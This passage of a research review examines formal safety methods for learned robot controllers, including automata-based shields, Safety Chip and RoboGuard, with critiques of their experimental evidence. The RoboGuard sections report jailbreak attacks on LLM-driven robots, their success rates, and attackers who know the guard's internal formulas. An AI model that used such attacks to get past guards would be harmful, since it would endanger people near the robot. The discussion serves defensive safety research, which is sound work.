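The automaton contributed little to collision avoidance, because the rule about the wall and the table stays the same throughout the task. One good state and one bad state can express that rule, and the rest of the automaton tracks the three goals. The box and the ellipsoid in the hot-dog task don't change either, so an engineer could have written their barrier functions by hand. The automaton matters more for rules that depend on what has already happened, such as not closing the gripper before it reaches the object.

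### Success in simulation

Manganaris and colleagues tested the method much more thoroughly in simulation, on a point moving in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot called Ant. For each combination of robot and task, they trained five networks from different random starts and ran each 16 times. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for the three tasks with a safety rule.

| Task | Point | Quadcopter | Ant |
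|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100 | 95 | 85 |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60 | 97.5 | 87.5 |
| Circulate between two goals and always avoid a region | 62.5 | 82.5 | 77.5 |

In these figures, a run counts as a failure if the robot breaks the safety rule or never reaches a goal, so they are not collision rates. The forbidden regions also existed only in the task description, so a simulated robot could pass through one without hitting anything.

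The 60 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across the five networks. A spread that large around that average is possible only if three networks succeeded in every run and two failed in every run, so the outcome depended entirely on the random start of training. For the cabinet, Manganaris and colleagues report results for one policy, and its 16 successes don't show how often the same training would produce a policy that good.

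The simulations do provide some evidence about whether the automaton is responsible for the safety. An older method, the Logical Options Framework, also takes its task from an automaton, but it penalizes unsafe steps during training instead of excluding actions. It succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of runs on the tasks without a safety rule and in at most 15 per cent on the tasks with one. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of excluding actions.

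A better comparison keeps the automaton and changes what the safety network predicts. When the network predicted the discounted sum of future violations instead of the lowest future reading, average success on the safety tasks fell from 75 per cent to 5 per cent. Correctly identifying the unsafe transitions with an automaton was therefore not enough. Most of the success in these simulations came from how the safety network learned to recognize dangerous actions.

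### Why the learned value lacks the game's guarantee

The solution of a safety game covers every state of the model, whereas a network learns from the situations in its training and estimates the rest. If the network gives a dangerous action a positive value, the robot may take that action, and no later step checks the estimate.

Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges to the best policy that respects the limit. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited updates for every state-action pair, and a γ that approaches 1. They note that finiteness is a standard assumption and that more general theorems could relax it. But in the experiments they had to cap γ slightly below 1 to learn accurate values, and they list a cap of 0.98. The cap makes distant danger look smaller. With readings of +1 and −1, an unavoidable crash 35 or more steps ahead has a positive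 predicted minimum. This hardly matters for a hand that can stop almost at once, but it could matter for a heavy machine that has to brake early.

The predicted minimum is also an average over possible outcomes. With the same readings, an action with a 10 per cent chance of a crash has an expected minimum of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the limit of zero. Any action with less than an even chance of a crash would pass. Raising the limit to 0.98 would reduce the permitted risk to 1 per cent, if the network's estimates were that accurate. A strict shield would block any action that could lead to a crash in its model, however small the chance.

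Retraining causes a further problem because the learned safety value predicts what will happen under a particular policy and changes when that policy does, unlike the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, which is independent of the learner. The main argument for the proof view therefore doesn't apply to the learned safety value.

Manganaris and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, writing that shielding can enforce safety more robustly but typically requires a discrete abstraction of the environment or known dynamics. Their own method needs neither. That is a strong reason to use it on a four-legged robot with eight joints, whose contact with the ground is hard to model. It is a weaker reason to use it for the cabinet, where the researchers knew the exact geometry, only the arm moved, and there were only six actions. Dividing the space into 100 steps in each direction gives a million hand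 positions, and an ordinary computer could solve a safety game of this size.

Such a shield would protect only the hand. To also keep the elbow from hitting the cabinet wall, the model would have to include the angles of all six joints, which at 100 values per joint gives a trillion combinations. This may be one reason shields synthesized by solving a game are hard to find on robot arms.

### The nearest test with a model-checked controller

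A short literature search found no physical arm test in which a game-solved or model-checked shield blocked a learned controller's actions. Researchers have physically tested filters built by other means, such as reachability filters on model cars and geometric shields for vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

The closest match for robot arms comes from manufacturing. In *Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) worked with a replica of a British company's work cell, where an operator hands workpieces to an arm that carries them to a spot welder. They modelled the process, including human and sensor errors, as a system with random outcomes. Software then searched a set of possible safety controllers for the best ones, and a model checker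 verified them.

If somebody comes close to the active welder, the chosen controller has to switch the welder off and stop the arm. It can let work resume after the person has left. It uses data from a laser range finder and a light barrier.

This controller was generated through model checking, and it can override an arm. But the arm follows a fixed process, so there is no learned policy to correct. Pandemic restrictions also limited access to the laboratory, so Gleirscher and colleagues ran their randomized tests in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. They checked the running code against properties they had already verified on the model. Even on the real arm, these tests would not have shown whether a shield can catch a network's mistakes.

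Their survey of safety measures also shows that many other components may prevent accidents during a run. Standards for collaborative robots describe modes that slow the arm as a person approaches, limit its force, or stop it when somebody enters the shared space. If one of these modes activates during a test of a learned controller, the arm may stay safe because of that mode rather than the shield.

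### How an experiment could assign the credit

The basic experiment is to run the same policy from the same starting positions with the shield on and off. Kim and colleagues did this with their simulated lidar robot, but neither the hot-dog article nor the cabinet article reports this comparison on the real arms.

A team can switch the shield off after training to test whether the finished robot relies on it, or train a new policy without it, as Li and colleagues did, to test whether the robot would have learned to be safe anyway. The two tests may give different answers. A network that has always had a shield may never have learned to avoid obstacles, so it could crash constantly once the shield is gone, even if a network trained with penalties instead would have done well.

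A team could test whether the automaton itself matters by keeping the filter on and replacing the automaton's conditions with a fixed list of forbidden regions. In the cabinet, this should not affect collisions, because the forbidden regions never change. A better test would be a task in which a region is off limits only until the robot reaches its first goal.

A log of interventions is just as important. If the shield never changes an action during a run, the arm would have moved the same way without it, so the run is no evidence that the shield works. Keeping this log takes almost no extra work for a barrier function, because the optimizer already calculates a correction at each step, and any nonzero correction is an intervention. The method of Manganaris and colleagues removes unsafe actions before the robot chooses, so the log would also have to record which action the reward network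 would have picked without the limit. The same applies to preemptive shields, such as those Pranger and Könighofer use in training.

A well-trained policy may go near an obstacle so rarely that the log stays almost empty. A deliberately unsafe policy, such as one that always steers the hand toward the wall, solves this problem because the shield has to act in every run. It also tests the central claim for synthesized shields, that they work whatever action the controller outputs.

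A laboratory could safely run such a policy on a real arm with the shield off by replacing the wall with a forbidden region of empty space above a table, so that the arm would hit nothing. The simulated tasks of Manganaris and colleagues also used forbidden regions with no physical obstacle in them. A motion-capture system like the one in the hot-dog experiment could measure how far the hand enters the region with the shield on and off, including any overshoot caused by the arm's momentum. Whether the robot's sensors can detect a real obstacle would need a separate test.

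## Whether obeying rules about tasks amounts to physical safety

The most complete published figures for automata on physical robots are for two mobile robots, Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot and Clearpath's small wheeled Jackal. On both, a language model turns an English request into a series of named actions, and an automaton checks those actions against a set of rules. Both systems belong with the automata that only check plans, because neither solves a game.

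"Go to the shelf" is a single symbol in the automaton, although the robot may spend a minute moving between chairs and people to carry it out. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decision safety, which is whether a behaviour is appropriate in its context, from action safety, which is whether the motion respects physical limits such as clearance from obstacles. It places RoboGuard, the system on the Jackal, among the methods that work on decisions and cannot guarantee physical safety while the robot moves. How much this limitation matters depends on how much of the danger comes from bad decisions.

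### A monitor for the next action

In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) put a monitor called Safety Chip between a language model and the robot. A designer writes the rules in English, and a language model helps to translate each one into LTL. The model first picks out the phrases for objects and places. The software matches these phrases to a list of known objects and replaces them with letters, so that "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge" becomes "Don't pick up A before putting B in C". The model translates this simpler sentence, and the software puts the objects back. The software then joins all the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. A person who knows LTL checks the formulas before the robot uses them. Yang and colleagues rely here on earlier research, which found that even experts check a formula more easily than they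 write one.

The language model proposes one action at a time. For each proposal, the monitor works out which facts would change, including facts that would be true only briefly during the action, and steps the automaton through these changes. It blocks the action if a change would break a rule or make it impossible to satisfy all the rules. The software then prompts the language model for another action and includes an explanation of the breach, because a model told only that its proposal failed will probably propose something similar. A language model writes the explanation, but only the automaton determines whether there was a breach.

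In one of the Spot tasks, the robot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules. The language model first proposed walking to the bedside table, where the book was. One rule said "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf", which in LTL is

¬at(bedside table) W at(bookshelf).

W stands for "weak until", which works like U except that the second event never has to happen. The robot had not yet been to the bookshelf, so the monitor blocked the action. The model then proposed going to the bookshelf first and the bedside table second, and the monitor allowed both steps. At the table, the robot found the book and the model proposed picking it up. The monitor blocked this action too, because another rule required the robot to turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book, and the machine was still off. The robot went to the coffee machine, came back and took the book.

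Two later vetoes stopped the robot from finishing early. It still had to visit the television and put some mail on the office table. It also had to visit a statue, because a rule required this after any visit to the hallway. The language model had never proposed going to the hallway, but the robot had crossed it on the way from the bookshelf to the bedside table, and the monitor tracked this. A rule that something must eventually happen is not technically a safety rule, but a monitor can enforce it on a finite run by preventing the run from ending until the rule is met.

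### What the Spot figures measure

The team had recorded the test area's 23 objects and landmarks in Spot's map. There were two tasks, and the team increased the number of rules for each step by step, up to ten, running each task twice at each step. The agents received the objects' states from the software and used ready-made skills for moving and grasping. Yang and colleagues assumed that the checked formulas were translated correctly and that nothing mechanical would fail, because they wanted to test planning under complex rules. If the number of rules rose one at a time from one to ten, each agent had 40 runs, which is few for a claimed rate of 100 per cent.

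The team compared Safety Chip with two other agents. One was the same language model with the rules written into its prompt. The other was Code as Policies, an older method in which a language model writes a Python program for the whole task. The team also ran Safety Chip in VirtualHome, a household simulator, on 20 tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules covered only rooms, such as which to enter first or how often the agent could enter one, and another also covered objects. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke no rule.

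| Agent | Spot | Simulated, rooms only | Simulated, rooms and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 34 | 56 | 56 |
| Code as Policies | 55 | not tested | not tested |
| Safety Chip, unchecked formulas | not tested | 84 | 94 |
| Safety Chip, expert-checked formulas | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On Spot, Safety Chip and the agent with the rules in its prompt each completed the task in 98 per cent of runs, while Code as Policies completed it in 53 per cent. With more than five rules, the prompted agent broke at least one in every run. In three further tests, the rules contradicted the task. Safety Chip abandoned the task without breaking a rule, while the other two agents tried to finish it and broke the rules.

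The scores of the other two agents are out of date, because all the agents used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since tested newer models on long household tasks with safety rules in the prompt. In the 2026 version of their paper, about 90 per cent of the plans from GPT-5.5 and 92 per cent of those from Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rule. The tasks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 34 per cent, but prompting alone clearly works much better than it did. About one plan in ten still breaks a rule, so the models' plans need a check when the rule matters.

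Safety Chip's 100 per cent safety score follows from its design, provided the formulas and the facts about the objects are correct. Yang and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent entered a state that the automaton classes as invalid, and the monitor blocks exactly the actions that lead to such states. The physical runs therefore show that the software worked on a real robot and that the language model could still find a permitted way to finish the task, but they provide little evidence about injuries or damage.

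Most of the rules were about where the robot had to go first, and it could follow them all and still do something unwise. In the book task, it was judged fully compliant after switching on a coffee machine and walking away from it. Touching the machine seems to have counted as switching it on, since the transcript records only a "touch" there before the monitor allowed the robot to take the book.

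### Rules written from the robot's map

Safety Chip needs a designer who knows in advance which rules a building requires. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) designed RoboGuard, the system described in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, to avoid this requirement. It starts from three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. They also designed it to handle users who try to talk the robot's language model into causing harm, which is a harder situation than the one Safety Chip was designed for. The paper appeared in March 2025, and a robotics journal accepted it in February 2026.

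As the robot drives around, it builds a map in the form of a graph. Some nodes are regions that the robot can enter, others are objects and people, and the links show which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object. A second language model receives the general rules, a list of the robot's functions and the current map. It reasons in writing about how each rule applies there, and then produces formulas such as

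G ¬goto(region 1),

which forbids the robot ever to go to region 1. This second model never sees the user's request, so the user cannot argue with it.

A program then turns the proposed plan into a sequence of symbols and runs it through an automaton built from the formulas. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, which means the sequence satisfies every formula, the robot receives the plan. If it doesn't, the algorithm returns the safety formula in place of the plan. The robot then only has to satisfy that formula, and it can satisfy "never go to region 1" by standing still. The algorithm as printed accepts or rejects the whole plan and doesn't keep the harmless parts of a rejected one, although Ravichandran and colleagues describe the result as following the user's plan as far as safety allows. They call this step control synthesis, but the printed procedure only checks a finished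 plan.

RoboGuard's rules depend on what is in the robot's map. In one physical run, a user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard generated no restriction and let the robot explore. Once the robot's software added a person to the map, RoboGuard generated a formula that stopped the robot from driving toward that person.

### Simulated and physical counts

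In the best-known result, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot executed from 92.3 per cent to under 2.5 per cent in simulation. The team wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests and tried them in three kinds of environment, giving 210 attempts for each method of attack. The environments were based on a laboratory, a floor of an office building and the grounds of an office park, almost 20,000 square metres in all. To simulate them, the team took maps that the robot had built on site, added and removed regions and objects, and gave the resulting text to the language models. The simulation covered only the map, so the attempts tested plans and did not involve braking or steering.

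The physical tests used the same software on a Jackal robot with a depth camera and lidar. They included five versions of each harmful request, 35 in total, and ten harmless tasks, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs. The table shows how often the strongest prepared attack succeeded.

| Test | Harmful requests | Success without RoboGuard | Success with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maps | 210 | 92.3% | 2.3% |
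| Physical Jackal | 35 | 100% | 0% |

The Jackal also completed all ten harmless tasks with RoboGuard running, so the guard did not get its score by refusing everything. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better physical result to easier scenarios, since they could make the simulated maps harder than the real sites. They also simulated attackers who knew progressively more about the guard. The attack success rate rose to 5.2 per cent for an attacker with access to both the map and the guard's internal formulas.

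All these percentages measure how often attacks succeeded. They don't measure how close the Jackal came to a person or whether it bumped into a desk during a harmless task. A standard navigation package, ROS Move Base, drove the robot. The tests don't show how well it avoided collisions, and if it did avoid them, that wouldn't be because of RoboGuard.

### Harm without a collision

A robot can do harm without touching anything, so rules about its tasks can matter for safety even when they don't prevent collisions. Two of the seven harmful requests were to park across an emergency exit and to secretly film someone. A robot could do either while keeping its distance from every obstacle, and a filter that only prevents collisions would permit both.

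Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, tested a collision filter on a Spot robot in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. In 15 runs, the robot's controller tried to take it somewhere it should not go, and the filter stopped none of them. This is partly because the team chose tasks in which avoiding obstacles is not enough, but such situations are ordinary. For example, a sign may warn of a wet floor that a robot could easily walk onto. The team's own system, CORE, also uses camera images to work out which areas to avoid, and it stopped 13 of the 15 runs.

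Some hazards suit an automaton very well because they depend on the order of actions and hardly at all on the path of the gripper. In one such case, Zhan and colleagues asked a language model to plan how a Franka arm should heat vegetables in a microwave that already had an aluminium can inside. The rule is that the microwave must never run with metal in it. One plan removed the can first and the other did not. When the team carried out both plans on a real arm, the second broke the rule, as it had in simulation. Zhan and colleagues correctly add that this agreement reflects the level of description the two settings share, and does not show that results transfer from simulation to reality in general.

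Checking named actions also keeps part of the proof view's main attraction, which is that failures are easier to locate. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's output always satisfies the generated formulas, whatever plan the first language model proposes. When a harmful plan gets through, the cause must be a missing or wrong formula, or a map that does not match the world. An engineer can improve the part that writes formulas without changing the checker.

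### Errors in the rule

The proof takes the formulas as given, so it would hold even for a useless formula. Ravichandran and colleagues write that safety is "contingent on the alignment" between the generated formulas and what the designer means by safety. If the second language model fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, for example, the automaton will approve a plan to fetch it.

In the researchers' own experiments in simulated office buildings, the guard let 4.3 per cent of attacks through. When they stopped the second language model from reasoning in writing before it produced formulas, the figure rose to 12.8 per cent. Making the model's output more random as well raised it to 25.7 per cent. The automaton worked the same way throughout, so the sixfold increase came entirely from worse formulas.

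The unchecked version of Safety Chip had the same weakness. Expert checking raised its safety from 84 to 100 per cent on the room rules and from 94 to 100 per cent on the wider set. Task success also rose, from 76 to 98 per cent on the room rules and from 88 to 98 per cent on the wider set, because a wrong formula can forbid harmless actions as well as permit dangerous ones. The unchecked version did worse on the room rules, even though they were simpler.

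A mistranslated rule can look quite convincing. The translation prompt for Safety Chip contains worked examples for the language model to imitate, and one of them has the rule backwards. The English is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A". The formula next to it is

¬grabbed(A) W at(B),

which forbids the robot to pick up A until it has reached B. Suppose A is a pair of protective gloves and B is a furnace. A robot that fetches the gloves first, as the English requires, breaks the formula. One that goes straight to the furnace satisfies it. The automaton would block the first robot and wave the second one through, with no sign of a fault. There is no evidence that this example caused the errors in the tests, but it shows why the expert's check matters.

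Newer language models still write incorrect formulas. Zhan and colleagues checked whether the formulas that models wrote were logically equivalent to the correct ones. GPT-5.5 got 71 per cent right and Claude Opus 4.7 got 76 per cent. The older DeepSeek-V3.1 did better than both, with about 85 per cent.

An expert could catch many of these mistakes, but only if the rules exist before the robot sets off. RoboGuard writes its formulas while the robot is driving, and no expert reads them before they take effect. However, rules written in advance may not suit the site. In the CORE team's simulations, the robot avoided 17 per cent of the unsafe tasks when a language model wrote the rules without any information about the site, against 93 per cent when a model wrote them from camera images. Designers therefore face a trade-off between having rules checked and fitting them to the site. One compromise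 would be for an expert to approve a fixed set of rule templates, which the robot would fill in with objects from its map. That would prevent reversed formulas, but the robot could still fail to recognize an object.

A correct formula can also miss a harm if its symbols don't describe the event that causes it. RoboGuard's symbols stand for actions, and goto(region 3) means that the robot drives to region 3 by the most efficient route. Suppose region 2 has a wet floor, the formula is G ¬goto(region 2), and the shortest way to region 3 leads through region 2. Unless the planner lists every region on the way, the plan contains no forbidden symbol and the automaton accepts it. Safety Chip avoids this error, since it detected that Spot had crossed the hallway. But it too records only facts such as "in the hallway", not whether anyone else was there or how fast the robot was walking.

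Zhan and colleagues tried to measure the danger that remains below the level of the plan. They had language models choose detailed actions in AI2-THOR, a simulator with object positions and some physics, and looked for hazards such as a lit candle close to paper. About 67 per cent of runs with GPT-5.5 and 55 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7 were free of violations, far below the 90 and 92 per cent for plans. The comparison is rough because the plans came from a different simulator with different tasks, and some of the drop may reflect harder tasks. Zhan and colleagues attribute many of the violations to the exact positions that the models specified and to low-level controllers that had no safety checks. An automaton that reads only action names could not have caught either kind of violation.

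### Scoring harm apart from the rule

Neither the Spot test nor the Jackal test can show how much physical safety comes from obeying task rules, because neither measured physical harm separately. An experiment that did would score every run twice, once by whether the automaton detected a breach and once by instruments independent of the automaton, such as contact sensors on furniture and ceiling cameras that measure the robot's distance from people. The team would have to define harm before the runs began, for example as any contact, or any approach within half a metre of a person at more than walking pace.

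The most informative runs would be those where the robot kept every rule and still did harm. If these were rare over a wide range of tasks, rule-keeping would be a fair measure of physical safety. If they were common, a 100 per cent safety rate such as Yang and colleagues report would be weak evidence that people near the robot were safe. Runs where the robot broke a rule but harmed nobody would also be worth counting, because they show where the rules are stricter than necessary.

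The team should also repeat the tasks with the task check and a collision filter switched off, separately and together, using foam figures in place of people. It would be worth testing ordinary mistakes as well as hostile users, because the RoboGuard tests concentrated on hostile users as the worst case, but a robot in an office will more often receive a vague request from a well-meaning person.

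*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) scores the guard's verdict and the resulting hazard separately. It reports that attacks got past RoboGuard in 82.05 per cent of cases but led to a hazard in only 23.85 per cent, so an attack can get past the guard without causing a hazard. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for robots, but all its runs were in simulation, and the paper warns that they do not establish safety in a real laboratory.

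A language model would be a cheaper way to identify harmful runs than instruments, but it looks like a poor substitute. When Zhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge simulated runs, it correctly identified 95 per cent of the safe ones but missed or misdiagnosed nearly 83 per cent of the unsafe ones. A physical test that relied on such a judge could make an unsafe robot look safe.

The CORE test comes closest to the experiment on real hardware, because CORE turns its rules into boundaries on the floor and enforces them on the robot's motion with a control barrier function. Over 30 runs, half of them with safe tasks, the robot failed four times. The team traced one failure to an overly cautious rule written by the vision-language model, and the other three to software that misplaced or misidentified what the rule referred to, a kind of perception error that matters more outside the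 laboratory. The barrier function caused none of the failures. So few runs provide only weak evidence, but they suggest that once the rules are connected to the robot's motion, the weak points are writing the right rule and correctly locating and identifying what it refers to.

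## Whether a guarantee computed on a grid holds for a moving machine

CORE kept its robot inside safe boundaries with a filter that works on continuous positions. A synthesized shield works on grid cells, so it protects a moving robot only if its finite model correctly predicts which cells the robot can enter next.

### What makes a grid model sound

A grid model is sound if every real motion that starts in a cell ends in one of the cells that the model lists as successors. For a cell c and an action a, the condition is

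{ f(x, a, w) : x ∈ c, w ∈ W } ⊆ T(c, a).

Here x is the robot's true state, f(x, a, w) is its state one step later, and T(c, a) is the region covered by the listed successor cells. The disturbance w stands for anything the action does not determine, such as wheel slip or a weak battery. W is the set of disturbances the designer has allowed for. The condition must hold for every cell and every action the shield may permit.

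If the robot always ends a step in one of the successor states the game lists for its action, the game's guarantee holds for the robot at each step. The shield permits only actions whose listed successors all lie in the winning region, so the robot stays in that region and the same argument applies to the next step.

A grid model can need more than one successor cell per action even if the robot moves perfectly, because the robot may start anywhere in its cell. Suppose the cells are 0.25 m long and the robot moves 0.3 m in a step. From the near edge of its cell it lands in the next cell, and from the far edge it lands in the one after that, so the model must list both. If wheel error can lengthen or shorten the step by 6 cm, a robot at the near edge may travel only 0.24 m and stay in its cell, so the model must list that cell too.

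*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) uses a simple rule to model movement on a grid. The controller commands a move of u cells from position s, the environment adds any whole number d up to a fixed limit, and the model includes every resulting position s + u + d. In the paper's two-dimensional car model, d can never exceed the commanded move, so a parked car stays parked. This is reasonable for wheel slip but would not cover somebody pushing the car.

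The robot's estimate of its position is also inexact. If the estimate may be wrong by 0.1 m, x must range over every point within 0.1 m of the cell, and the list of successors grows again. The condition also covers only the start and end of each step. A robot that moves 0.3 m between decisions could clip the corner of a table and still finish the step in a safe cell, so the designer must also enlarge the forbidden cells or check the whole path.

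### Cell size, speed and delay

These errors add up for a hypothetical model car that drives at 3 m/s toward an obstacle and can brake at 4 m/s². Its readings are 0.1 s old, its position estimate may be wrong by 0.1 m, and the grid cells are 0.25 m wide.

| Source | Calculation | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Old readings | 3 × 0.1 | 0.300 m |
| Braking | 3² / (2 × 4) | 1.125 m |
| Position error | given | 0.100 m |
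| Unknown place within the cell | one cell width | 0.250 m |
| Total | | 1.775 m |

The car therefore needs about 1.8 m of clearance, and the grid accounts for only a seventh of it. Halving the cell size would reduce this by 12.5 cm. But if the brakes slow the car at 3 m/s² instead of 4, the braking distance grows by 37.5 cm, so measuring the brakes matters more than refining the grid.

Refining the grid also takes much more computation. A floor of 10 m by 10 m has 1,600 cells of this size, and with 16 headings and 8 speeds the model has 204,800 states. Halving the spacing in all four dimensions multiplies that by 16, to about 3.3 million. An ordinary computer can still handle this, but adding one walking person, who may be in any of the original 1,600 cells, increases even the coarse model to about 328 million states.

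If the speeds in the grid are spaced too widely, the shield can treat a car with working brakes as if it had none. Suppose the 8 speeds are bands 0.5 m/s wide, the controller decides every 0.1 s, and full braking takes off 0.4 m/s per step. A car near the top of its band may still be in the same band after braking for one step. A sound model has to include that outcome, and in the game the environment can choose it every time, so the modelled car can brake forever without slowing down.

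To avoid this, braking for one step must always slow the car enough to leave its current speed band. Here, that requires either steps of at least 0.125 s or bands no wider than 0.4 m/s. Designers therefore have to choose the grid spacing and step length together, and a coarse grid may be useless even if it is sound.

### What late observations cost

A late reading enlarges the set of states the robot may be in. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* accounts for this in the game used to synthesize the shield and measures the effect in simulation. With a delay of δ steps, the shield receives the state from δ steps ago and has a record of the δ actions issued since. It computes every state the system could have reached under any possible behaviour of the environment, and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. In the paper's driving model, a pedestrian can walk 1 m in each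 half-second step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian last seen at the kerb could be anywhere within 3 m of that spot, and the shield must allow for all of these positions.

An incremental algorithm first solves this game without delay, discards the losing states, solves what remains for a delay of one step, and so on for longer delays. Discarding states early loses nothing, because a state that the controller cannot defend with fresh information cannot be defended with old information either. The more obvious method attaches a queue of pending actions to every state, which makes the number of states grow exponentially with the delay.

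In the first experiment, a robot collects treasures on a small grid and must never collide with a child, who chases it while moving partly at random. Two correcting shields replace unsafe actions in different ways. One favors actions that lead to states far from danger, and the other favors actions that lead to states that remain safe under long delays. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

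| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures, far from danger | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Treasures, tolerant of delay | 41.3 | 33.9 | 31.8 | 27.5 |
| Interventions, far from danger | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |
| Interventions, tolerant of delay | 85.0 | 95.9 | 106.9 | 122.7 |

With the first shield, a delay of three steps reduced the robot's treasures by 37 per cent and increased interventions by about a third. A delay of one step caused half of that reduction. The choice of replacement action made little difference, and the researchers note that the two shields usually picked the same action.

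The second set of experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic vehicle motion. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights. The model records each car's distance in steps of 2 m up to 100 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20 m/s, which makes about 1.15 million combinations. *Towards Responsible AI*, the doctoral thesis that extends this research, reports that synthesis took 1.5 seconds without delay and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps. The shield also braked earlier as the delay grew, and it kept switching on and off because the worst cases it guarded against did not occur. No cars collided in any scenario tested.

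The researchers overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking to account for the simulator's continuous motion. This is safe in front of a wall, where stopping early does no harm. It is less clearly safe at a crossing, because a car that brakes harder than predicted could stop in the path it was about to clear. A sound model of a crossing would include the whole range of braking strengths.

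In the pedestrian scenario, the shield occasionally had no safe action available. The researchers attribute this to discretization errors and report that no violation followed. This cannot happen if a run begins in the winning region and the model is sound, because every successor the model lists then has a safe action. So the simulated car must sometimes have landed in a cell that the model did not list as a successor. The soundness condition therefore failed even in a simulator, where every motion can be measured exactly.

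Cano Córdoba's thesis describes the driving model as one that "reflects the reality most of the time". That isn't enough for a strict shield, because the proof requires the model to be accurate at every step. Cano Córdoba expects a finer grid to make discretization errors negligible, which is plausible for rounding errors but not for errors caused by a wrong braking figure.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

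A robot can avoid every collision and still brake so hard that its load falls off. Cano and colleagues argue that ordinary shields, which divide physical states into safe and unsafe ones, are "too coarse" for many physical applications. A designer who wants limits on speed or acceleration has to add these quantities to the model by hand, as the wall example did with speed. Their method derives them from the robot's recent positions. If s is the position and τ the length of a step, then

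speed = (s now − s one step ago) / τ

acceleration = (s now − 2 · s one step ago + s two steps ago) / τ².

A limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, requires the shield to remember one more position than a limit on acceleration does. A limit on speed is of order 1, a limit on acceleration is of order 2, and so on. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for a limit of order k needs to remember at most k positions, including the current one, and that some games require all k.

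This memory makes the game larger. A direct algorithm has to consider every sequence of k positions, so the researchers also use a staged algorithm that adds the limits one derivative at a time. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then the pairs of positions that also respect the speed limit, and so on, discarding losing sequences at each stage. On a grid of 470 by 120 positions with limits on four derivatives, the staged algorithm took 19 seconds on a laptop and the direct one took 48 seconds. A simpler method that stores one extra position did not finish within a minute. On a somewhat wider grid, with a faster car and looser limits, none of the three finished in time.

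In simulated drives, the shields with higher-order limits kept the car away from high speeds and sharp turns, and the car took longer to finish. These drives took place in a grid world whose moves follow the model exactly, so they provide no evidence about soundness.

Applying the method to a real car would also require very small cells. With cells of width h and time steps of length τ, the calculated speed is always a multiple of h/τ and the calculated acceleration a multiple of h/τ². For the illustrative car, with 0.25 m cells and 0.1 s steps, these increments are 2.5 m/s and 25 m/s². A car driving at a steady 3 m/s usually advances one cell per step but advances two every fifth step, so its calculated acceleration is 25 m/s² at that step and −25 m/s² at the next. Calculating acceleration in increments of 1 m/s² with the same time step would require cells 1 cm wide.

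Errors in the position estimate make this worse, because the formula can sum as many as four of them before dividing by τ². An error of 0.1 m could change the calculated acceleration by 40 m/s². A physical robot would do better to measure its speed and acceleration directly and include them in the state, although this adds dimensions. Cano and colleagues are right that many physical rules concern more than position, but their experiments don't show that a grid of positions is suitable for enforcing them.

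### A model car that learned on the track

The closest physical test used F1TENTH model racing cars, which are a tenth the size of real ones. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a neural network on one of these cars without first training it in simulation. A program they call a supervisor checked each steering command and replaced unsafe ones.

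The supervisor's safe set was computed on a grid before the car drove. Each grid cell is 2.5 cm wide, and the car's heading is divided into 41 segments of roughly 9 degrees. The computation starts with every state on the drivable part of the track. It then removes each state from which none of nine steering angles leads to a state still in the set, and repeats until nothing changes. The remaining states form the viability kernel. At each step, the supervisor uses a model of the car to predict its next position and heading, and accepts the command if that state is in the kernel.

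This is almost the calculation behind a synthesized shield. It uses no automaton, but that matters little because the rule "stay on the track" needs no memory. The important difference is that the environment has no moves. The set in the paper's formula for the next state ranges only over the steering angles that the controller may choose. The formula has no term for slip, delay or position error, and the model resets the car's sideways slip to zero before each prediction. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a car that drifts a few centimetres wide of its predicted position.

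When the supervisor rejects a steering angle, it uses one from a standard pure pursuit controller instead, which steers toward a point ahead on the centre line. The kernel shows that some safe steering angle exists, but the supervisor as described does not check that the pure pursuit controller's angle is safe. In practice this controller may well have helped, because it steers toward the middle of the track instead of keeping the car just inside the safe set.

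The physical training run took about ten minutes and covered two laps at a constant 2 m/s. The car located itself with lidar and a particle filter, which compares the lidar scan with a map at many candidate positions. After every 20 steps, the car stopped while the network learned from the new data. The run had around 800 steps at ten per second, so the car moved for only about 80 seconds.

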